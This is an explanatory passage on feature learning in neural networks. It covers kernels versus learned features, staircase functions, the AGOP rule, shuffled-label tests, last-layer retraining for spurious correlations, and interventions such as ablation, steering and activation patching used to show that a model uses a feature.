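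We can see this in a network with only two weights:

F(x) = c·[(w₁² − 1)x₁ + (w₂² − 1)x₂].

Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The gradient with respect to w₁ is 2c·w₁x₁, and similarly for w₂, which makes the kernel

K(x, x′) = 4c²·(w₁²x₁x₁′ + w₂²x₂x₂′).

Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the right answer is always x₁. Training then leaves w₂ at 1 and raises w₁² to 1 + 1/c. With c = 100, the trained kernel weights the first coordinate 1.01 times as heavily as the second, so training is lazy. With c = 0.01, it weights the first coordinate 101 times as heavily. The network fits the data equally well in both cases, but in the second case the labels have reshaped the kernel. If the right answer had been x₂, the kernel would have weighted x₂ more heavily instead.

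Whether a network learns features depends on its scaling as well as its width. Very wide networks become lazy under the scaling that NTK theory assumes, but *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers developed another scaling, the maximal update parametrization, so that networks would keep learning features as they get wider.

### Climbing a staircase

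Staircase functions show why a changing representation can save a lot of data. Let the input have 30 coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the network predict the number

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The other 27 coordinates are irrelevant. At the start, only x₁ correlates with y. The average of y·x₁ is 1, while the average of y·xⱼ is zero for every other coordinate, including x₂ and x₃.

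Now take one ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, w·x + b). Its weights get no gradient from inputs on which it is inactive. On the other inputs, the push on weight wⱼ depends on the average product of xⱼ and the network's remaining error. If the weights start near zero and b is positive, the unit is active on every input, and only w₁ grows. Once w₁ exceeds b, the unit is active only when x₁ = 1, and on those inputs the target is simpler:

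| The unit is active when | Target on those inputs | Coordinate that newly correlates with it |
|---|---|---|
| always | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ | x₂ |
| x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 2 + x₃ | x₃ |

With x₁ fixed at 1, the term x₁x₂ equals x₂, so w₂ starts to grow. A unit with a suitable bias can then become active only when both coordinates are 1, and its weight on x₃ starts to grow. Learning each term gives gradient descent a signal for the next one. If the target were x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single coordinate would correlate with it, and there would be no simpler term to learn first. A network can still learn such a product, because random starting weights give it a weak signal, but learning it is harder.

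Göring and colleagues, following Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues, use a more general version called the merged-staircase property. It requires an order of the terms in which each one adds at most one new coordinate to those already seen. (Göring and colleagues print "at least one", but x₁x₂x₃ alone would meet that condition.)

A fixed kernel can't climb in this way. After training on n examples, its predictor is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. With 30 coordinates, there are 4,060 uncorrelated products of three distinct coordinates. On average across these products, n functions can capture at most n/4,060 of a product's variance, and a kernel that treats all coordinates alike should do no better on x₁x₂x₃ than on the others. With 400 examples, it therefore captures at most about a tenth of that term's variance.

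Göring and colleagues used a staircase with eight terms, the longest of which is a product of seven of the 30 coordinates. There are 2,035,800 such products, so a kernel of this kind can learn at most 1% of the longest term, even from 20,000 examples. Each term contributes 1 to the target's variance of 8, so missing only the longest leaves a squared error of about 1. A network trained on 20,000 examples had a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Networks began to outperform their kernels by orders of magnitude at about 1,000 examples, and the same happened with polynomials that depend on only three directions in a 20-dimensional input. On CIFAR-10, however, the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000 images.

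### Which directions a layer amplifies

To learn a staircase, a network has to find the few coordinates that matter. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed an explicit rule for this in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. Their "features" are directions in a layer's input, where a direction z corresponds to the function z·x.

If a layer has the weight matrix W, it stretches a direction z of length 1 to the length ‖Wz‖, and ‖Wz‖² = zᵀ(WᵀW)z. The matrix WᵀW therefore contains the amplification of every direction. The rule compares it with the average gradient outer product (AGOP),

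G = (1/n)·Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, not with respect to the parameters. The number zᵀGz is the average squared slope of the output along z. According to the rule, WᵀW in a trained network is proportional to Gˢ for some power s. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used s = 1 here, and later papers often use s = 1/2. In other words, a layer amplifies the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

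For the three-term staircase, the slopes along the relevant coordinates are 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, x₁ + x₁x₃ and x₁x₂. Their average squares are 3, 2 and 1, and the product of any two averages zero. G is therefore diagonal, with entries 3, 2 and 1 followed by 27 zeros. The output of a layer that followed the rule would not depend on the irrelevant coordinates, leaving only eight distinct inputs to learn about.

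Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between WᵀW and G was above 0.85. In four tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile, the correlation in the first layer was at least 0.97. G also indicated that a network trained to detect lipstick was responding to the eyes. The network's test accuracy was 90.8%. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with the same person's lips lowered it by 3.7 points, while replacing the region around the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

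Some of the agreement between the two matrices is automatic. If we write the network as f(x) = g(Wx), the chain rule gives ∇f = Wᵀ∇g, and so G = WᵀMW, where M is the average outer product of the gradients of g. f therefore has zero slope along any direction that W discards. If M is a multiple of the identity, the rule holds exactly with s = 1. One of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' theorems covers this case, with Gaussian inputs and random, infinitely wide later layers. The theorem holds for any W, even an untrained one, so the agreement alone doesn't explain how W came to favour some directions. Their other proofs cover training, but only in narrow cases, such as a single gradient step from a first layer of zeros.

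Stronger evidence for the rule is that it can add feature learning to a method that otherwise has none. The recursive feature machine fits a kernel predictor, computes G for it, uses G to weight each direction when comparing inputs, and repeats these steps. On pictures of planes and trucks with a small star whose colour revealed the class, this raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 100%, although training accuracy was 100% from the start. On the tabular tasks, its average accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without G and 79.4% for neural networks.

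Later papers have qualified the rule. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the match is usually close but imperfect, and varies with the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the rule holds exactly with s = 1/L in linear networks with L layers, if the layers start balanced. If each layer stretches a direction by a factor a, WᵀW has a factor of a² in that direction and G has a factor of a²ᴸ, so the power has to depend on depth.

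They also give a counterexample, a simple ReLU network that computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) from inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. Its W is the identity, which amplifies all directions equally. But the function's average squared slope is 3/4 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together and 1/4 along the other, so no positive power of G is proportional to WᵀW. Wider networks can compute the same function and obey the rule.

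Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a different relation from the fact that training has stopped. With weight decay of strength λ, the gradient of the loss and the pull of the weight decay must then cancel. Multiplying that condition by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ))·Σ (∇ℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. In ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did at the end of training. For most of training, though, it matched them poorly.

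They also constructed data on which the AGOP rule fails badly. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the slopes along x₃ and x₄ are zero, so G lies almost entirely along x₁ and x₂. The rare other inputs force the network to learn both terms, and most of its weight goes to the larger term, x₃x₄. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.07 for the AGOP and 0.994 for their own relation.

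When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP with their relation in the recursive feature machine, average accuracy on tabular data was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% for the AGOP. The algorithm's success is therefore good evidence that reweighting input directions helps, but not that networks use the AGOP to reweight them.

### Strength and quality

A network that changes its representation doesn't necessarily improve it. Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning, which is how much the representation changes, from the quality of the learned features. They measure quality by the gap

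Δ(m) = (test error of the network's initial NTK) − (test error of the trained network),

with both trained on the same m examples. The gap is large for staircases and close to zero on CIFAR-10 up to about 10,000 images. A gap of zero doesn't mean that the network's features are bad, since the initial kernel may already suit the task.

They claim that existing definitions of feature learning measure only strength, and that strength doesn't predict generalisation. To test this, they trained some networks on true labels and others on shuffled ones. A network can memorise shuffled labels but can't predict new ones, so a measure that indicates quality should differ between the two kinds of network. They tested three families of measures.

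**Change in the NTK** measures the strength of feature learning as one minus the alignment between the initial and final kernels. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this strength did not differ between true and shuffled labels. On the staircase, the kernel changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. Göring and colleagues argue that this difference isn't robust, because multiplying the output by 100 removed it while hardly changing the test error.

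The rescaling result is odd because a multiplier of 100 should make training lazier, and a lazy network should do no better on a staircase than its kernel. These networks trained for 3,000 passes over the data with weight decay and AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels the scale of the gradients, so the multiplier may not have had its usual effect. Göring and colleagues also write that the learning curves for true and shuffled labels became indistinguishable, which can't be right if the error on true labels stayed low.

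**Change in the last hidden layer.** This family uses the inner product of two inputs' activations in that layer as the kernel, and the kernel's eigenfunctions as the features. Göring and colleagues counted how many eigenfunctions it takes to account for 95% of the trained network's output. A small number means strong feature learning. The measure didn't distinguish true from shuffled labels on either task.

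**Superposition.** The last family of measures follows Elhage and colleagues in treating features as directions. A feature's dimensionality is 1 if it has a dimension to itself, and close to 0 if the network hasn't learned it or if it shares a dimension with many others. A version of the measure for inputs instead of features did not differ between the labels.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the features themselves. According to the main text, the first layer developed a sparse pattern, with most dimensionalities near zero and a few larger ones, when the network trained on 20,000 true labels but not when it trained on shuffled labels. The caption under the histograms attributes the sparse pattern to the shuffled labels and refers to the final layer. The main text's account is more plausible for the first layer, because only eight of the 30 coordinates matter to this staircase,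 so training on true labels should shrink the weights on the other 22. A plot in the appendix also shows the share of zeros in the first layer rising at around the dataset size where the network overtakes its kernel. If the main text is right, this measure detected useful features in one case. Göring and colleagues still don't consider it a reliable measure of feature quality, because the pattern fades in deeper layers and depends on the output scale, and in most tasks nobody knows in advance which inputs are relevant.

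Another result in the appendix qualifies the main claim. The number of eigenfunctions needed to express the target function, rather than the network's own output, closely followed the test error. The last hidden layer therefore contains information about generalisation, but extracting it requires knowing the right answers beyond the training set. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* also does not rely on measuring change. Its theory uses the kernel at the trained parameters, however far it is from the initial kernel, and can account for a drop in the number of dimensions the model effectively uses.

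### Whether shuffled labels are a fair test

Training a network on shuffled labels is a fair test of the claim that a large change in representation is by itself a sign of good generalisation. The claim fails if the representation changes as much when the network memorises shuffled labels as when it learns the true ones.

But people who credit feature learning with better generalisation usually compare networks trained on the same labels. Fitting shuffled labels is a different task, and it may require large changes in the representation because the network has to separate inputs that are similar under its initial kernel. Feature learning could be equally strong on both tasks even if stronger feature learning always improved generalisation on the true labels. Testing that claim requires varying the strength of feature learning while keeping the labels fixed.

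Yeom and colleagues varied the amount of feature learning in four standard image classifiers by changing the output multiplier c, where a smaller c gives more feature learning. They trained every network until it fitted more than 99% of the training labels. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 was highest at an intermediate value of c. In one network it rose from 53.6% at the default setting to 59.8% at c = 1/16, then fell at smaller values. So more feature learning helped up to a point, which a comparison of true and shuffled labels couldn't have shown. These experiments didn't use data augmentation, which might change the best value of c.

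The proposed explanation for the decline comes from a two-layer ReLU network that has to separate two Gaussian classes. When feature learning is strong, the hidden units turn towards the average training example of their class before the loss falls much, and then roughly keep that direction. With limited data, this average differs from the true class mean, so units that align too closely with the average fit the sampling error. When feature learning is weaker, the units keep more of their random starting directions, and the network can overfit in more ways. The best setting balances these two sources of error. With unlimited data, the sample average would equal the true mean, and the strongest feature learning would be best.

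*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) also finds that learned features can be worse than random ones. It compares the features after a single large gradient step with the initial features, and maps the conditions under which each gives the lower test error. Conversely, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that a network whose features never change can still begin to generalise long after it has memorised its training data.

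A measure can also pass the shuffled-label test without indicating better predictions. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) analysed a network with one hidden layer, using a theory of the probability distribution of its weights after training. In the limit where the numbers of hidden units and training examples grow in proportion, the network's average prediction has the same form as a fixed kernel's, apart from an overall rescaling.

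Training still changes the network's hidden layer. The weights become correlated in a way that depends on the data, and the distance between the average activations of the two classes shifts. Corti and colleagues computed this distance for 1,000 photographs of airplanes and cars at different temperatures, where a higher temperature means the network fits its data more loosely. The distance peaked at an intermediate temperature. Randomising the labels or making the network much wider nearly removed the peak.

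This measure therefore responds to real structure in the labels, even though the network predicts no better than a suitably rescaled kernel. This result is better evidence for Göring and colleagues' distinction between strength and quality than their own shuffled-label tests, at least for this type of network.

### Selecting inputs by relevance

In other tasks, performance improves as the representation changes. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks that learn the product of four coordinates out of 35. The networks train by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, so after long training their weights are samples from a known probability distribution. That distribution is too complicated to solve because each neuron's best weights depend on all the other neurons. A mean-field theory replaces the influence of the other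 neurons with its average, which leaves a problem about a single neuron.

The theory predicts that the weights stay as random as they were at the start of training when there is too little data, and suddenly align with the target once the number of examples passes a critical value. The trained networks aligned somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples, although there are 52,360 possible products of four coordinates. By the counting argument above, a fixed kernel that treats coordinates alike could capture at most 2% of the target from 1,000 examples.

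But the networks' test error then fell much faster than the theory predicted. After the transition, only nine of 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target, and their weights on the four relevant coordinates were much larger than on the others. Göring, Nam and colleagues explain this by a feedback loop. A neuron that happens to be slightly better aligned gets a larger gradient and improves further. As it improves, the remaining error falls, so the other neurons get smaller gradients and weight decay shrinks their weights. Describing the network by an average neuron can't capture this, because it treats all neurons alike.

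Their remedy is to give each input coordinate its own penalty on large weights. The penalty falls as the weights on that coordinate grow, which lets them grow further, and rises if they stay small. With this change, the theory closely matched the networks' test error across different dataset sizes and noise levels. The match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be, because they designed the change to reproduce what they had seen in trained networks, but the change adds only one adjustable quantity per coordinate.

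In the plain theory, the more coordinates the input has, the less noise the network can tolerate and still learn the target. They also proved that in the modified theory, this tolerance depends only on the number of relevant coordinates, provided that these have a slight advantage to begin with. The AGOP rule describes much the same selection of inputs, but here it follows from a model of the weights. It works because the target depends on so few coordinates, whereas in photographs hardly any pixel is irrelevant to every image. Göring, Nam and colleagues caution that the model may work best for sparse tasks like this one.

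Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, extend this kind of reasoning to deeper networks by giving up exact predictions. They start from the probability that a network with random weights already computes something close to the target. The smaller this probability, the more examples are needed to make such a network likely after training, and they prove that this number is at least proportional to minus the logarithm of the probability.

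The estimate comes from comparing the ways a layer could produce the target. The layer could leave its features as they are, amplify one of them across all its neurons, or dedicate a few neurons to it. Each option carries a penalty, and the combination with the smallest total penalty gives both the predicted type of feature learning and the rate at which the required data grow with input size and network width. For a given network, the option with the smallest penalty can differ between targets, so how much a representation changes depends on the target as well as on the network's output scale.

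## What it takes to show that a trained model uses a feature

Theories of feature learning describe what training tends to produce. Finding out whether a particular network uses a feature requires examining that network, because a feature can go unused for several reasons. It may predict the label but add nothing to what other features provide. The network may never compute it, or may compute it but give it little influence on the output.

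### Useful but redundant

Suppose f₁ measures how furry an animal looks and has a usefulness of 0.8, while f₂ has a usefulness of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.75 with f₁. The squared error of a linear model is lowest when the error is uncorrelated with each feature, which gives two equations for the weights:

w₁ + 0.75w₂ = 0.8

0.75w₁ + w₂ = 0.6

The solution is w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0. The second feature predicts the label only as well as its resemblance to the first implies, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. It could be a noisy copy of the first, such as 0.75f₁ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.66. In that case, f₂ adds no information about the label once f₁ is known, so the best classifier ignores f₂ under other standard losses too.

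The linear loss in the simplified model of Ilyas and colleagues ignores this overlap. If the length of the weight vector is capped at 1, the weights end up at 0.8 and 0.6. The output then has a correlation of 0.76 with the label, worse than the 0.80 of f₁ alone. So the claim that a classifier uses every useful feature depends on a loss that ignores redundancy.

With squared loss, the weights change a good deal with the correlation between the two features:

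| Correlation of f₁ and f₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.37 | −0.63 |

In the last row, a feature that correlates positively with the label gets a negative weight, because subtracting it removes noise that the two features share. A feature with no usefulness can get a large weight for the same reason. In the earlier example of a contaminated feature, f = (r + z)/√2, where r equals the label and z is pure noise. Although z alone doesn't predict the label, a model that can also measure z can compute √2·f − z, which always equals the label.

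Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on how long it is trained. With a correlation of 0.75 and both weights starting at zero, gradient descent first raises both. The weight on f₂ peaks at about 0.25, when the weight on f₁ has reached 0.47, and then slowly returns to zero. Stopping training early therefore produces a model that uses f₂, even though the fully trained model does not.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* has separate quantities for prediction and use. It measures how predictive a feature is by β, the average of label times feature, which is the usefulness ρ without the scaling. It measures how strongly the output relies on the feature by γ, the inner product of the feature's direction in the network and the direction that the output reads. In its simplified linear model, the feature directions stop changing when

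βᵢ = Σⱼ γⱼ·E[fᵢfⱼ].

For two scaled features, these are the equations above with γ in place of w, so a feature can have β = 0.6 and γ = 0.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. In the paper, a feature is an input variable, but the distinctions also apply to features that are functions of the input. A variable may be unrelated to the label, or it may add no information once the others are known. The best model of some class may do equally well without it. Or the output of a particular function may never change with it. Researchers often test a feature's importance by removing it and retraining. That shows whether a model of this kind can do as well without the feature, but not whether the existing model uses it.

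Their simplest example has two inputs that are always equal, x₁ = x₂, and a target equal to both. The functions x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ make identical predictions on all the data. The second depends on x₁, since changing the input from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises its output from 0 to 1, but the data contain no input where x₁ and x₂ differ. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a variable matters to the true function exactly when it adds information about the target, provided that the inputs determine the target, no input is determined by the others, and some regularity conditions hold. Inputs that are merely correlated, like neighbouring pixels in a photograph, still satisfy the second condition. But if two inputs are almost equal, functions like the two above still make almost identical predictions on the data.

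### One function, many descriptions

Suppose a model computes f₁ + f₂, and f₁ and f₂ have a correlation of 0.75. Their sum has a standard deviation of √3.5 ≈ 1.87, so g = (f₁ + f₂)/1.87 is a properly scaled feature. We can describe the model as using two features, f₁ and f₂, with weight 1 each, or as using one feature, g, with weight 1.87. Both descriptions give the same output for every input, including inputs altered by an adversary, so no test of the model's behaviour can distinguish between them.

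Elhage and colleagues' view that "cat plus car" is a mixture of features must therefore rest on something besides the input-output function, such as how the network computes that function.

Inspecting a network's weights and activations doesn't always show which features it uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, f₁ and f₂, and the output is their sum. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives the activations (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2. If we rotate the output weights to match, they become √2 and 0. The second network computes the same function as the first, but one of its neurons is unused. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Applying an invertible matrix to the embedding and its inverse to the next weights can change every coordinate without changing the model's output.

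Applying a ReLU to each neuron separately breaks this symmetry, because rotating before a ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its neurons are special directions. Training may align features with these directions, though it often doesn't.

In other cases, two networks behave the same way but compute their outputs differently. One network can work out whether exactly one of x and y is true by checking that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another can check for "x without y" and for "y without x", and answer yes if it finds either. The intermediate features differ, and someone who inspects a network's internals can tell which ones it has.

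Which explanations a researcher can rule out depends on which manipulations are available. Joshi and colleagues compare this to telling apart two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them doesn't help, but bringing a magnet near them does. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts a researcher studies, analysing those texts alone can't separate a feature for sentiment from one for topic.

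### Learned but overridden

A network can also compute the intended feature and still give answers that follow a different feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by keeping a trained network's representation layer and replacing only the linear classifier after it.

They first trained the whole network as usual. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 photographs of landbirds on land and 1,057 of waterbirds on water, but only 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. They then discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small set in which all four groups were equally common. The earlier layers didn't change, so any improvement had to come from information already in the activations.

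They did the same with CelebA and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the network has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a shortcut. In CivilComments, it has to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a shortcut. "Worst group" in the table is the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately. The average weights the groups by how common they are in the training data.

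| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because the old last layer suited the training distribution, where the shortcut really does help.

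The networks trained on Waterbirds used the bird, but a strong enough background overrode it, so calling the bird feature "present but unused" would be too strong. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the original network, with its original last layer, classified 93.7% of the worst group correctly, compared with 73.8% on the full photographs. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background in training got 94% on grey and 38.4% on full photographs. Its class scores were roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied much of what they needed to recognise birds.

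The purer case is a network without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues put a 0 or a 1 above a second picture, as Shah and colleagues had done, and trained a ResNet-20 on images in which each half determined the label. When the halves disagreed, the network's accuracy in the worst group was 0%, because it relied only on the top digit. A new linear classifier could still identify the lower picture from the activations with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing. It did much worse if the lower picture was a car or a truck, unless the top digit had not matched the label in at least 1% of the training images. How much a network learns of the harder feature therefore depends on how much harder it is and on whether the easier one ever fails to predict the label in training.

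Retraining the last layer isn't always enough to make a network follow the intended feature. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed shape rather than texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with misleading textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. The last layer accounts for part of the preference for texture, but the earlier layers contribute too.

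Later papers narrowed the original claim:

- Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. It could raise accuracy in the worst group, but the retrained model remained susceptible to the shortcut.
- Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key attributes on the way to the last layer. Training the new classifier on selected activations from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.
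- *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that earlier layers were often far more useful on data that differed from the training data. Classifiers on those layers often did about as well without any of the new data as a retrained last layer did with it.

Given these results, if nobody can recover a feature from the last hidden layer, the network may still have computed it in an earlier layer and then dropped it.

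Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why last-layer retraining works even when the new data are not fully balanced. They first suspected that ordinary training squeezes the examples of each class together, and that retraining on fresh examples then finds a boundary with a wider margin. Their experiments didn't support this. Retraining helped when the new data were better balanced between groups than the old, but not when the balance was the same. So the old last layer used the shortcut because it was fitted to data in which the shortcut was predictive, not because optimisation had failed. Retraining fitted the layer to data in which the shortcut wasn't predictive.

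The shortcut also remains in the network. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining the last layer changes how much each feature contributes to the output but doesn't make the shortcut any harder to decode. Measuring only what the activations contain would show no difference between the network before and after retraining.

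### Variance and importance

When two features can be decoded from a layer, the more prominent one does not necessarily affect the output more. For example, if f₁ and f₂ have equal variance, a layer could hold 10·f₁ in one neuron and f₂ in another, and the output could give these neurons weights of 0.1 and 1. The two features then affect the output equally, although the first accounts for 100 times as much of the layer's variance.

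Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that training produces such imbalances without anyone building them in. Their networks had 32 binary inputs and two separate outputs. The correct easy output was the value of one input, and the correct hard output was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. The two features were independent, and the network needed both because each determined a different output, unlike in experiments on shortcuts, where a network can use either feature to predict the same label. The trained networks got both outputs right on all the test inputs.

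The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations they could predict from each feature's value. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only around 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

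Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways, and may represent intermediate steps instead of the final result. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the relevant inputs (16 patterns for the four-input sum). The gap disappeared only when they used this broader measure on networks that had learned the hard feature first.

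Features present in half of the examples also took up more variance than equally difficult ones present in a tenth, although the networks computed both without error. Transformers showed similar effects on sequences of letters and on artificial sentences, where features the network output earlier were usually more prominent.

The direction of the imbalance varies. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons) slightly favoured the hard feature. All these networks were small and their tasks artificial, so the exact proportions shouldn't be expected in other systems.

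Because of this imbalance, methods that look for the directions with the most variance can miss a feature the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network's activations, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their training penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and a feature with little variance contributes little to those errors.

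Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. A network trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed easy features.

The imbalance can still affect later training. The researchers trained new classifiers on these representations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy feature. A feature's variance may therefore be a poor guide to its role in the existing network but still help determine which feature a new classifier trained on that network's representations uses.

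### Changing the input, the activations or both

To show that a network's output depends on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. The simplest way is to change the input. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test and Hermann and colleagues' reliance score both work this way, and neither requires access to the network's parameters.

Changing only the intended feature is difficult. Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the upper digit in some test images to see whether the network could use the picture below it. They noted that this might not remove the digit's influence, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank space may look more like a 1. If every function of the input is a feature, this problem is unavoidable. Any change to a photograph alters many functions of its pixels at once, so the experiment can show only that the output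 depends on at least one of them.

Researchers can instead intervene on the activations. In an ablation, they remove a feature's direction by subtracting each activation's component along it. This also affects other features whose directions overlap with it, as happens in superposition. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.5 and only the second feature is present, removing the first direction still reduces the reading of the second by a quarter. Setting an activation to zero can also create a state that never occurs on real inputs.

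According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if removing a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary for it under the conditions tested, but another feature might compensate on other data. An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a network ignores a feature, because another feature may be compensating. Suppose a network answers "cat" whenever it detects ears or a tail. On photographs that show both, removing either feature leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it.

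The opposite intervention adds a feature's direction. If this produces the behaviour, the direction can be sufficient in that context, but the experiment skips the computation that would normally activate it. The effect also depends on the strength of the intervention. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment that set a "transit infrastructure" feature in the language model Claude 3.0 Sonnet to five times its highest observed activation. When asked for the best way to reach a nearby grocery store, the model changed its answer from walking to walking across the bridge. This shows that the direction is related to bridges, but not how much it affects answers at the strengths that occur in ordinary use.

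Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They succeeded in basic cases, but the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes.

Activation patching avoids extreme values by using values that the network itself produced. Researchers run the network on two inputs, say a cat and a dog, and copy some activations from the cat run into the dog run, though the resulting combination may be new. Copying the whole representation layer always turns the answer for the dog into the answer for the cat, because the output depends only on that layer. This would happen whatever features the network used, so it is not evidence that the network uses furriness. Copying only the component along one direction is more informative, provided that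 this direction carries furriness and not also the background.

Lampinen and colleagues combined decoding with intervention in their small networks. For each feature, they computed the difference between the activations predicted when it was present and when it was absent, and added or subtracted multiples of it. They could reverse the network's answers about the easy feature on every test input without changing any answer about the hard one. They could do the same for the hard feature without affecting answers about the easy one, except when the changes to the activations were extremely large. Smaller changes were enough for the hard feature because it accounted for less of the variance in the activations.

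This is good evidence that the network used both directions, but Lampinen and colleagues see two limits to intervention experiments. Researchers usually choose what to intervene on by first looking for strong correlations, so they may never test a less prominent feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also override a subtler feature that normally affects the output.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the different kinds of evidence with a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at one layer predict when the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer need not cause it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. That doesn't show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result extends to new ways of bypassing refusal. Further evidence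 is needed to show which change would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered. An average over many prompts isn't enough, because the same change may have opposite effects on different prompts.

### Definitions that require causal relevance

Some definitions of a feature include these tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface. Its activation must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" a concept. Ronge and colleagues adopt a similar two-part test from Timo Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the input contains the concept, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is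 active whenever the network adds, and the network can no longer solve addition problems without it.

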